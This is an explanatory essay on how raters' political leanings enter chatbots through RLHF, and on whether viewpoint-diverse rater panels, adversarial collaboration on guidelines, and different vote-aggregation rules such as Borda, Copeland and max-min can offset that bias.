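# Offsetting trainers' biases with raters of opposed views and with adversarial collaboration

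## How raters' leanings reach a chatbot, and two ways proposed to offset them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this first stage, called pretraining, the model will continue any text it receives, including offensive text. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, to give answers that people judge to be good. Many of these judgements come from raters, people whom a developer pays or invites to compare or score the model's answers. If many raters share a political leaning, that leaning can pass into the chatbot.

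One proposal for offsetting raters' leanings is to pick raters from opposed political camps, in the hope that their leanings cancel. The other is to have opponents write the raters' instructions together. An answer that both camps like, or one that sits halfway between them, can still be false, so each remedy should be judged by whether it helps a chatbot say what is true.

### From written instructions to a trained chatbot

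The developer first writes rating guidelines, which tell raters what counts as a good answer, such as one that is accurate, polite or free of dangerous advice. The developer then collects questions, has the model produce several answers to each, and asks raters to rank the answers or pick the better of two. Where several raters judge the same pair, an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, combines their judgements into a single label. The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, and then uses those scores to adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes this sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the dominant method of its kind.

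The reward model deserves a closer look, because it stands in for the raters on all the answers they never see. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If 70 percent of raters chose A, the scores end up about 0.85 apart, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. The gap is the same whether those raters chose A because it was accurate or because it flattered their party. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only as far as raters reward it.

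A leaning can enter this process at four points, starting with the choice of questions. A developer who collects many questions about police misconduct and few about shoplifting will train the chatbot more thoroughly on one side's concerns, even if the raters are fair.

The wording of the guidelines also matters, since small changes can shift people's replies a good deal. Coyne's examples show that wording can even change the task. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to report on other people, while one asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" has to use their own knowledge. When guidelines name certain newspapers or agencies as reliable, many political questions are settled before rating begins. Some developers also check raters' answers against the company's own, so a rater who disagrees with the company looks careless.

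Raters' leanings also enter through their individual judgements, which is the route most people think of. A rater who reads two answers about immigration may sincerely find the one they agree with clearer and better argued.

Finally, the developer has to combine the judgements. If seven of ten raters belong to one camp and three to the other, and all vote with their camp, a majority vote records only the larger camp's judgement, while keeping the percentages preserves the 70/30 split. Coyne considers a single verdict defensible when raters are judging an objective fact, but prefers percentages when the aim is to learn what a community thinks.

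Some of this appears in finished reward models. Yang put 493 questions from American opinion surveys to seven publicly available reward models, converted their scores for each possible answer into a distribution of opinion, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models. For groups defined by political party, the average rank correlation between models was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, which does not fit a simple explanation based on progressive raters. However, the comparison cannot identify who rated the training data, and a reward model can also pick up opinions from the pretrained model it was built on.

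Newer pipelines skip some of these steps. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot straight on the raters' choices, with no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human ratings with checks that a computer can run, such as whether code passes its tests. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) points out that developers often use these methods one after another on the same model. Human judgement is harder to replace on political questions, because a computer can check the answers to few of them.

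### Three kinds of political question

What a rater's leaning does to an answer depends on the question.

Some political questions have a checkable answer. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly figures that show whether the US unemployment rate fell between January 2021 and January 2023. A rater who answers out of party loyalty instead would be right only by chance.

Other questions are factual, but people who know the evidence disagree about what it shows. For example, there is an answer to whether a given minimum wage increase reduces employment in a given place, but economists interpret the studies differently. On such questions, a leaning tends to show up as misplaced confidence or as noticing flaws only in one side's studies. A truthful chatbot would describe the state of the evidence, including which side has the stronger case, if either does.

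Whether the state should execute murderers is a question of values. Two people can agree on every fact about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions and still disagree about the death penalty, so no one can check a rater's preference against a record and mark it as an error. The chatbot can still be accurate about the relevant facts, and about what people believe and why.

Real questions mix the three. "Should we keep the death penalty?" is a question of values that also involves a disputed factual question (does it deter?) and a checkable one (how many executions took place last year?). Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate dimensions largely for this reason. On matters of fact, raters serve as witnesses, so a developer should want raters who know the subject or can look it up. When the question is what a community values, raters serve as a sample, so they need to resemble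 the community but don't need expertise. Coyne adds another role, in which a representative group of raters has some authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, whether or not a correct answer exists.

Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality when they judge facts, but a poor one when they represent a divided public. So a group of raters that mirrors the electorate has an obvious use on questions of values, but whether it helps on factual questions is much less obvious and needs evidence.

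### Acting on the judgements or on the guidelines

A camp is a group of raters who lean the same way on a given question. A camp's members can change from one question to the next, since two people who disagree about abortion may agree about tariffs. A viewpoint-diverse panel is a set of raters whom the developer picks so that opposed camps make up fixed shares of the panel, such as half each. The panel is meant to change the judgements while the guidelines stay the same. Its backers hope that where one camp errs in its own favour, the other will err the opposite way.

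In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a method in advance for settling or narrowing their dispute, then carry it out together. To apply this to chatbots, opponents would write the rating guidelines together. Opponents on the minimum wage, for example, could still disagree about whether it should rise, but they would have to agree before rating began on what kinds of studies count as evidence and how an answer should describe conflicts between studies.

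Each remedy addresses a source of bias that the other misses. A perfectly balanced panel will still produce slanted labels if it follows guidelines that treat one camp's favourite source as the final authority. Even with good guidelines, raters drawn mostly from one camp can interpret them in that camp's favour. Neither remedy offsets bias in the choice of questions unless its organisers extend it to that step.

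### The Washington Post test and its critics

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six AI models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It was 40 percent for Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an antidote to "woke" AI, and 50 percent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

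The Post's method soon drew criticism. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes that a reporter scored the answers and that each was limited to 30 words, which is barely enough for two arguments. A critic who reran the questions on GPT-5.5 got close to the published figure under the Post's instructions. The left-only share fell to 62 percent without the word limit, and to 34 percent without any of the Post's instructions on length and style. Language models scored the rerun, which still found a milder leftward preference. Critics also objected to the choice of questions. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and most conservatives would reject the answer that the Post counted as right-leaning. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus,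 so a chatbot could score as balanced by getting the facts wrong.

An earlier survey supports the Post's finding of a lean. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. The Post found the same two companies at the extremes a year later with a quite different method, which is some reason to take the ordering seriously even if the percentages deserve little weight.

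An answer can seem slanted without being false. Most of the topics in that study were trade-offs between values, where a reader can spot a preference but not an error. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents found them more neutral. Ambivalence may well improve an answer about the death penalty, but it makes an answer about the unemployment rate worse.

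### Where else a lean can come from

Testing a finished chatbot cannot show where its lean came from. Tam names raters' preferences, the make-up of the pretraining data and unplanned effects of post-training as possible origins. The evidence for the data is fairly strong. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six openly available training sets and used language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, models' positions correlated with those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models, which had been pretrained but not yet shaped by raters, already leaned the same way as the finished ones. These are correlations over a handful of issues, and only one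 family of models allowed a comparison across all the stages, but the findings make it hard to attribute the whole lean to raters.

A result on national loyalties suggests the opposite. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft after it strayed over the border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, though six out of seven could be chance.

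The paper's title claims more than its experiment shows. Raters are only one part of post-training, and Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell which part caused the shift or whether anyone intended it. They also allow that base models may have preferences that their questions failed to bring out. Both findings could easily be true, with views on welfare or migration coming mostly from the training text and national favouritism mostly from post-training.

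Post-training can also move a model towards the political centre. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and described access to abortion as "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the healthcare proposal in neutral terms and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The partisan pattern remained inside the model, and Tam argues that prompts signalling a user's politics could make it reappear in the model's answers.

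Work on a different model suggests that biases can grow late in training and without raters. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traces a range of biases, not specifically political ones, through the training of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The biased share was 35.8 percent after the model had learned from example dialogues, 46.2 percent after preference training and 51.5 percent after training with verifiable rewards, which is defined by using checks in place of human ratings.

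Companies' decisions while building a chatbot can also shape its values, according to Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms and politics at the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). Grok may be an example. It leaned left on many of the Post's questions but took a solely right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public view, and The Decoder suspects a deliberate intervention. Training for accuracy may not prevent political bias either, since reward models that researchers trained only to tell true statements from false ones have leaned somewhat left.

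To find out how much raters contribute to a chatbot's leanings, a developer would have to train the same base model twice with the same questions and guidelines, changing only the raters.

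## Theory: which errors cancel when opposed raters are averaged

Suppose a developer asks 50 people to score the accuracy of a chatbot's answer about immigration from 0 to 10, and uses the mean score as the label. Whether a politically balanced panel gives a better label than a one-sided one depends on the kinds of error the raters make. A simple statistical model helps to separate these errors.

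### The parts of a rating

rating = truth + shared bias + camp bias + individual noise

The truth is the score that the answer deserves. Shared bias is an error that both camps make in the same direction, such as scoring a fluent answer too high. Camp bias is an error common to members of one camp but not the other. Individual noise is error specific to one rater on one occasion, such as misreading a sentence, and it averages to zero over many ratings. The model applies only to factual questions because it assumes a true score.

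Averaging treats these parts differently. Every rating contains the same shared bias, so the mean contains all of it. Each camp's bias counts in proportion to the camp's share of the panel. Noise shrinks as the panel grows, because one rater's accidental high score tends to offset another's accidental low one. If a share p of the raters comes from camp A and the rest from camp B, then

error of the mean = shared bias + p × (A's bias) + (1 − p) × (B's bias) + average noise

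Statisticians usually square this error, so that overestimates and underestimates both count and large mistakes count for more, and then average it over many repetitions. With n raters whose noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, this gives

expected squared error = (shared bias + p × (A's bias) + (1 − p) × (B's bias))² + σ²/n

Suppose an answer deserves a 6. Both camps share a bias of +1 point, camp A has a further bias of +2, camp B has a further bias of −2, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2. Camp A's members give the answer 9 on average, and camp B's give it 5. (Some individual scores would exceed 10, the top of the scale, but the model doesn't include that limit.) If the panel has 25 raters from each camp, the camp biases cancel and the expected squared error of the panel's average is 1² + 4/50 = 1.08. If all 50 raters come from camp A, it is 3² + 4/50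 = 9.08.

Hiring more raters would barely reduce either panel's error. With 5,000 raters, the even panel's error would fall from 1.08 to about 1.00, and the one-camp panel's from 9.08 to about 9.00.

Fixing each camp's share of the panel in advance works a little better than drawing raters at random from an evenly split population, because a random draw sometimes produces a lopsided panel. In the example, drawing at random adds 0.08 to the expected squared error with 50 raters and 0.4 with ten. A lopsided population is a much bigger problem. If 70 percent of the people who sign up to rate belong to camp A, random draws will reproduce that lean no matter how many people the developer hires.

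### When the camps do not offset each other

Two opposed camps' biases cancel only if each camp's bias, multiplied by its share of the panel, is the same size. If the camps' biases are +2 and −2 points and camp A makes up 60 percent of the panel, 0.4 points of camp bias remain (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2). Adding the 1 point of bias from other sources brings the total to 1.4.

| Raters from camp A, out of 50 | Total bias | Expected squared error |
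|---|---|---|
| 50 | +3.0 | 9.08 |
| 30 | +1.4 | 2.04 |
| 25 | +1.0 | 1.08 |
| 20 | +0.6 | 0.44 |
| 13 | +0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.08 |

In the table, a panel with only 13 raters from camp A and the rest from camp B is more accurate than the even panel. It is almost exactly right, because camp B's harshness offsets the generosity that both camps share. A panel drawn entirely from camp B does as well as the even one.

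The developer cannot exploit this without knowing the truth, because they see only that one camp averages 9 and the other 5. Those averages would be the same if the answer deserved a 7 and there were no shared bias, or if it deserved a 5 and camp B were right. An even split is still a sensible default, because it gives the smallest worst-case error of any split if the shared bias is as likely to be −1 as +1.

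This assumes that the two camps are about equally wrong. If camp A's bias were +1 and camp B's −3, an even panel would have an extra error of −1, so with no shared bias it would give the answer a 5 when it deserved a 6. With the shared bias of +1 from the example, the two errors would cancel, and with a shared bias of −1 the panel would be 2 points too low. People who think one party is much worse informed on a topic are in effect disputing this assumption, and counting raters from each party cannot show whether they are right.

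### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan and the Santa Fe Institute, gives a more general formula. The expected squared error of a mean equals the squared average bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance between raters. Covariance measures how much two raters' errors move together from one question to the next. Adding raters shrinks the variance term but not the covariance term.

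If all raters have the same variance v and every pair's errors have the same correlation r, the variance of their mean is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). A panel of m independent raters would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, fifty raters are equivalent to 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than 5 independent raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that extra sources can lose their value very quickly when their errors are related.

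Even moderately correlated errors can make averaging much less useful, as recent tests of AI judges (language models that rate other models' answers in place of people) show. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 percent of such cases. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

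Human raters seem to do better, but how much better is uncertain. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset. This estimate may be too high, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of the same pool of people had chosen. If most of them made the same mistake, it was counted as correct and didn't add to the measured correlation between their errors.

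A developer who ignores the correlation will also be too sure of the result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared a statistical test that counted every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that counted each question once. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons between two systems, only the first test found a significant difference.

### Why an opposed rater can be worth more than many similar ones

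The formula also works when r is negative, and then a panel is equivalent to more independent raters than it has members. Opposed raters can have negatively correlated errors, because the questions one camp scores too high are the ones the other scores too low.

Suppose the raters in the earlier example judge many questions, and their biases keep the same sizes but vary randomly in direction. The shared bias is +1 on some questions and −1 on others. Camp A's bias is sometimes +2 and sometimes −2, and camp B's is always the opposite of camp A's. The errors of two raters from the same camp then have a correlation of 5/9, or about 0.56, while those of two raters from opposed camps have a correlation of −1/3.

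Averaging one rater from each camp gives an expected squared error of 3, of which 1 comes from the shared bias and 2 from noise. A panel of n raters from camp A has an expected squared error of 5 + 4/n, which stays above 5 however many raters the developer adds. Two opposed raters therefore have a lower expected error than any number of raters from one camp. The effective number of independent raters is 3 for the opposed pair, 1.8 for fifty members of one camp, and 8.3 for an evenly split panel of fifty. This number cannot exceed 9 for an evenly split panel of any size, because the shared bias remains.

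The correlation is negative only because camp bias is larger than shared bias. If the sizes were swapped, with a shared bias of 2 points and camp biases of 1, opposed raters' errors would have a correlation of +1/3. Adding opposed raters would still help, but much less.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* tests a version of this idea with people. In three experiments, some participants made estimates intuitively and others analytically, and crowds that mixed the two did better than crowds of either kind alone. In two of the experiments, errors were less correlated between an intuitive and an analytical judge than between two judges of the same kind. Mixed crowds did better even in the third experiment, where the intuitive judges were individually less accurate. The difference between judges did not come from politics, so the result supports the mechanism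 but doesn't show that choosing raters by party is a good way to make their errors less correlated.

Choosing raters by a label, such as the company that made an AI judge, may not make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of AI judges with the most correlated errors each combined models from different companies, so picking one judge per company would not have produced independent errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent errors by mixing strong commercial models with smaller, weaker ones, whose errors were only weakly correlated with each other. The effective number of judges rose from 1.9 for six strong judges to 3.8 for the mixed panel of eleven. But a majority vote of three strong judges was correct in 93.3 percent of cases, against 91.5 percent for the mixed panel. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was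 more accurate. A developer who picks raters for their politics faces the same trade-off between independence and accuracy if doing so means accepting people who know less about the subject.

### Disagreement and accuracy

Page is also known for an identity that he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

panel error = average individual error − diversity

Panel error is the squared distance between the panel's mean and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each rating and that mean. Suppose an answer deserves a 6 and two raters score it 9 and 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their mean is 7, and each rating lies 2 points from it, so diversity is 4. The panel's error is the average squared error minus diversity, 5 − 4 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (7 − 6)² = 1.

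So the mean is, on average, at least as accurate as a rater picked at random, and strictly more accurate if the raters disagree at all. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that this also holds for many other measures of error, as long as they are strictly convex, which roughly means that each further step from the truth adds more to the measured error than the last.

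Making a panel more diverse does not necessarily reduce its error, though readers often take the identity to mean that it does. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that adding diversity may raise the average individual error by as much or more. If the first rater above becomes more partisan and gives the answer a 10, diversity rises from 4 to 6.25, but average individual error rises from 5 to 8.5, so the panel's error rises from 1 to 2.25.

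*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise objects that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity. If every rater is exactly right, the panel is right too, but no amount of diversity guarantees this by itself. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* rejects using the identity as a reason to adopt the majority's opinion. A mean that is more accurate than a randomly chosen rater can still be less accurate than a well-informed one. If the second rater had correctly given the answer a 6, averaging it with the first rater's 9 would have made the label worse.

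### When a majority makes things worse

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about majority votes between two options. Suppose that each rater has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that raters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority of an odd-sized panel is right rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1.

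For example, if 101 independent raters are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each rater is right 45 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 percent of the time, and with 1,001 raters it is right less than 0.1 percent of the time. On such questions, a single randomly chosen rater is more likely to be right than the majority.

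The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues that Condorcet's two assumptions are rarely true together. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have read the same reports or think in the same concepts. Looking only at questions where these common influences are the same can restore independence. But on some of those questions the available evidence is misleading, and people are wrong more often than right.

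A later version of the theorem allows for this. Under its assumptions, adding raters improves accuracy only up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence they share. If that evidence points people the right way on 80 percent of questions and misleads them on the rest, accuracy approaches 80 percent as the panel grows.

Balance can help here, because the raters need only be right more than half the time on average. Suppose that on each political question one camp's members are right 80 percent of the time and the other's 30 percent, and which camp has the advantage varies. A panel of 101 split almost evenly would reach the right answer nearly nine times in ten. A one-camp panel would almost always be right on half the questions and almost always wrong on the rest. However, if the better-placed camp were right only 65 percent of the time, the average would fall below one half, and the balanced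 majority would be right only about three times in ten. (A simple majority is one of several voting rules, and others treat the smaller camp differently.)

### What opposed camps still share

How much a balanced panel can achieve therefore depends on how much bias its raters share. Researchers have measured some possible sources of this shared bias better than others.

Common misconceptions are the clearest case. In pilot tests for a study of crowd judgement, only 30 percent of American online workers...

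## Theory: how the rule for combining votes decides whether the majority dominates

Developers usually fit reward models to choices between two answers, not to scores out of ten. Combining choices works differently from averaging scores, and it can let a camp with a modest majority decide nearly everything, even when both camps would have accepted some other answer. This outcome is known as majority dominance.

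### A reward model as a voting rule

The Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts raters' choices from reward gaps, assumes that all raters share one set of underlying scores and sometimes choose the lower-scored answer by chance. If two camps of raters want different things, no single set of scores describes both, but the fitting procedure still produces one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the developer compares every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it competes against.

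The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version of it. If an answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, the fitting procedure raises its reward, and if it wins less often, the procedure lowers it. The procedure settles when, for every answer,

average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate. So answers with higher actual win rates must get higher rewards, which means the rewards rank the answers in Borda order.

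This proof assumes the model can give each answer whatever reward fits best. A real reward model scores all answers with the same set of parameters, so changing one answer's reward changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, the model can give the higher reward to an answer that every rater liked less.

### Two camps and a compromise

Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. Answer *a* argues for a rise, answer *b* argues against it, and answer *m* gives the case for each side. Camp A, with 60 percent of the raters, ranks them *a*, *m*, *b*. Camp B, with the other 40 percent, ranks them *b*, *m*, *a*. Both camps find *m* acceptable. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers.

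Camp A's larger numbers decide every pair. Answer *a* beats *m* and *b* by 60 to 40, and *m* beats *b* by 60 to 40. The Borda counts are therefore 0.6 for *a*, 0.5 for *m* and 0.4 for *b*. By symmetry, the fitted reward falls by the same amount d from *a* to *m* as from *m* to *b*, and matching *a*'s predicted and actual win rates gives

1/(1 + e^(−d)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2d)) = 0.6 + 0.6

The solution is d ≈ 0.27. The model then predicts that *a* will beat *m* 57 percent of the time and beat *b* 63 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent for both.

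Training magnifies the gap of 0.27. In the idealised version of the usual training method, the chatbot's new odds of giving an answer are its old odds multiplied by exp(reward/t). A smaller t lets training move the chatbot further from its earlier behaviour. With t = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained chatbot gives *a* about 93 percent of the time, *m* about 6 percent and *b* less than 1 percent.

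| Camp A's share of raters | Reward gap at each step | Chance of *a* | Chance of *m* | Chance of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 52% | 0.05 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 55% | 0.13 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.27 | 93% | 6% | under 1% |
| 70% | 0.58 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

An evenly split panel prevents camp A from dominating, but every pair then ties, so all three rewards are equal and training does not change the chatbot. If it rarely gave *m* before, it still rarely gives *m*. The thousands of ratings paid for on this question provide no information about which answer it should give.

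No other split would favour *m* either. Every rater ranks *m* between *a* and *b*, so its Borda count is always one half. The Borda count of *a* equals camp A's share of the raters, and that of *b* equals camp B's, so at least one of those two counts is always one half or more.

For the same reason, reweighting the camps doesn't help *m*. A developer with a 60/40 panel can count each of camp B's choices 1.5 times, which gives the camps equal influence and produces the same ties as an even panel. Reweighting also makes the results noisier. With 90 raters from camp A and 10 from camp B, each camp B choice has to count nine times, and the 100 raters then provide only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones (by the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). The developer also has to know each rater's camp and decide whether a camp with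 a tenth of the raters should have half the influence.

### Majority labels, broad appeal and duplicate answers

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A panel split 51 to 49 then produces the same labels as a unanimous one. Ali, Zhao and colleagues found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that toxicity fell less in models trained on majority labels than in models trained on all the ratings.

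Unlike Copeland's rule, the Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose camp B comes to prefer *m* to its own answer, *b*, and so ranks *m*, *b*, *a*, while camp A keeps its ranking and its 60 percent of raters. Now 40 percent of raters prefer *m* to *a*, and all of them prefer *m* to *b*, so the Borda count of *m* is 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. The Borda count of *a* is still 0.6, so the reward model gives *m* the higher score, even though 60 percent of raters prefer *a*.

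Halpern and colleagues describe this as a tendency to favour answers with broad appeal over polarising ones, which a developer might want on a question of values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the known failures of Borda-like rules, because they can reject an answer that would beat every other in a majority vote. It is a failure only if the developer thinks a 60 percent majority is entitled to its first choice.

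In this case, whether *m* wins also depends on *b* being in the comparison. Without *b*, *a* beats *m* 60 to 40. Adding reworded copies of *b* helps *m*. With three versions of *b*, the count of *m* rises to 0.85 while that of *a* stays at 0.6. Language models often produce several wordings of the same answer, so the rewards can depend on which answers the model happened to repeat. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates.

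Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If camp A's members pretend to like *m* least, ranking *a*, *b*, *m*, the Borda counts become 0.6 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.4 for *m*. Their favourite, *a*, then wins because they ranked *b*, the answer they actually like least, above *m*.

### The same raters with a different ballot

Now return to the original rankings and have the raters score the answers. Each rater gives their own side's answer 1, *m* 0.7 and the other side's answer 0. With 60 percent of raters in camp A, the averages are

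*a*: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

*m*: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7

*b*: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

So *m* wins, and it keeps winning until one camp has more than 70 percent of the raters. The raters and their opinions are the same as before, but the new ballot format lets *m* win, which no change in the panel's composition could do under the old one. A developer who wants to offset camp bias therefore has to consider both the ballot format and the panel's composition.

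Unlike the comparisons, the scores record how much each rater likes *m*. If both camps valued it at only 0.3, their rankings would be the same, but *a* would have the highest average. Fitting a reward model to scores by ordinary regression recovers the average score of each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that relies only on comparisons can always recover even the order of those averages.

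Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but a minority needs the information badly. A well-off student's slight irritation and a poor student's urgent need each count as one vote, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

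A developer can learn more from comparisons if each rater makes more than one. Halpern and colleagues note that, with one comparison per rater, an evenly divided panel looks the same as an indifferent one, because both produce 50/50 results. If every rater instead compares *a* with *m* and also *m* with *b*, half of a divided panel will choose *a* and then *m*, and the other half will choose *m* and then *b*. Indifferent raters would produce all four combinations about equally often. The developer could therefore tell that there were two camps, but not how much either liked *m*. The time that raters take to choose may give some indication of how strongly they feel.

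A weakness of scores is that raters can exaggerate them. If camp A's members claim that *m* is worth 0 to them, its average falls to 0.28 and *a* wins with 0.6. Camp B can't prevent this even by scoring *m* at 1. A few raters with extreme views can also shift an average substantially. The Borda count gives extreme views less weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be a safeguard in some settings, though it works against the low-income students in their example.

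None of these ways of combining votes takes into account which answer is true. Suppose unemployment fell over some period, and the question is whether it did. Answer *a* is that it fell, *b* that it rose, and *m* that the figures are unclear. If raters score the answers by how well they suit their side, as before, the averages favour *m*, which is false. Comparisons favour *a*, but only because camp A is larger, and they would favour *b* if the shares were reversed. On a checkable question, getting raters to judge accuracy therefore matters more than finding the right way to combine their approval.

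### Protecting the less satisfied camp

A max-min rule scores each answer by the satisfaction of whichever camp likes it least, and picks the answer with the highest such score. In the example, *a* and *b* each leave one camp with 0, while *m* gives both camps 0.7. So the rule picks *m* at 60/40, at 90/10 and at any other split. (*m* is also the answer of maximum equal approval here, and a bridging rule, such as the one behind Community Notes, would favour it too.)

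Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training chatbots this way. They first proved what they call an impossibility result about training with a single reward model. For any group of raters, they compare the ordinary chatbot with one trained only on that group's preferences, and measure how much worse the ordinary one is by the group's own standards. This difference, the alignment gap, satisfies

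alignment gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − group's share of the raters)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and C depends on the reward model and the strength of training. The guaranteed gap therefore grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. It remains even when the groups are equal in size, because the last factor is then one half.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. If two groups want opposite things, no single chatbot can serve each as well as its own chatbot would, whatever rule the developer uses. The max-min rule doesn't remove this conflict, but it changes who is served less well.

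To apply the rule, a developer needs a reward model for each camp, even if nobody recorded the raters' camps. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. They refit each model to its raters and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the chatbot, they find the least satisfied group and adjust the chatbot in that group's favour.

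The researchers tested this on simulated raters. In one test, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and the groups' relative sizes varied. When the groups were equal, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 percent of the choices of the group that was the minority in the other runs. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing, when the majority was twice as large, and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large. Its accuracy for the majority stayed between 72 and 73 percent at all the unequal ratios.

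The trained chatbots showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the model they started from, judging by each group's preferences. The chatbot trained with the max-min method won 57.5 percent of comparisons by one group's preferences and 60 percent by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model won 55 and 45 percent when one group supplied ten times as much data as the other, and 56 and 52 percent when the groups were equal. The advantage of max-min training therefore did not come only from correcting an imbalance.

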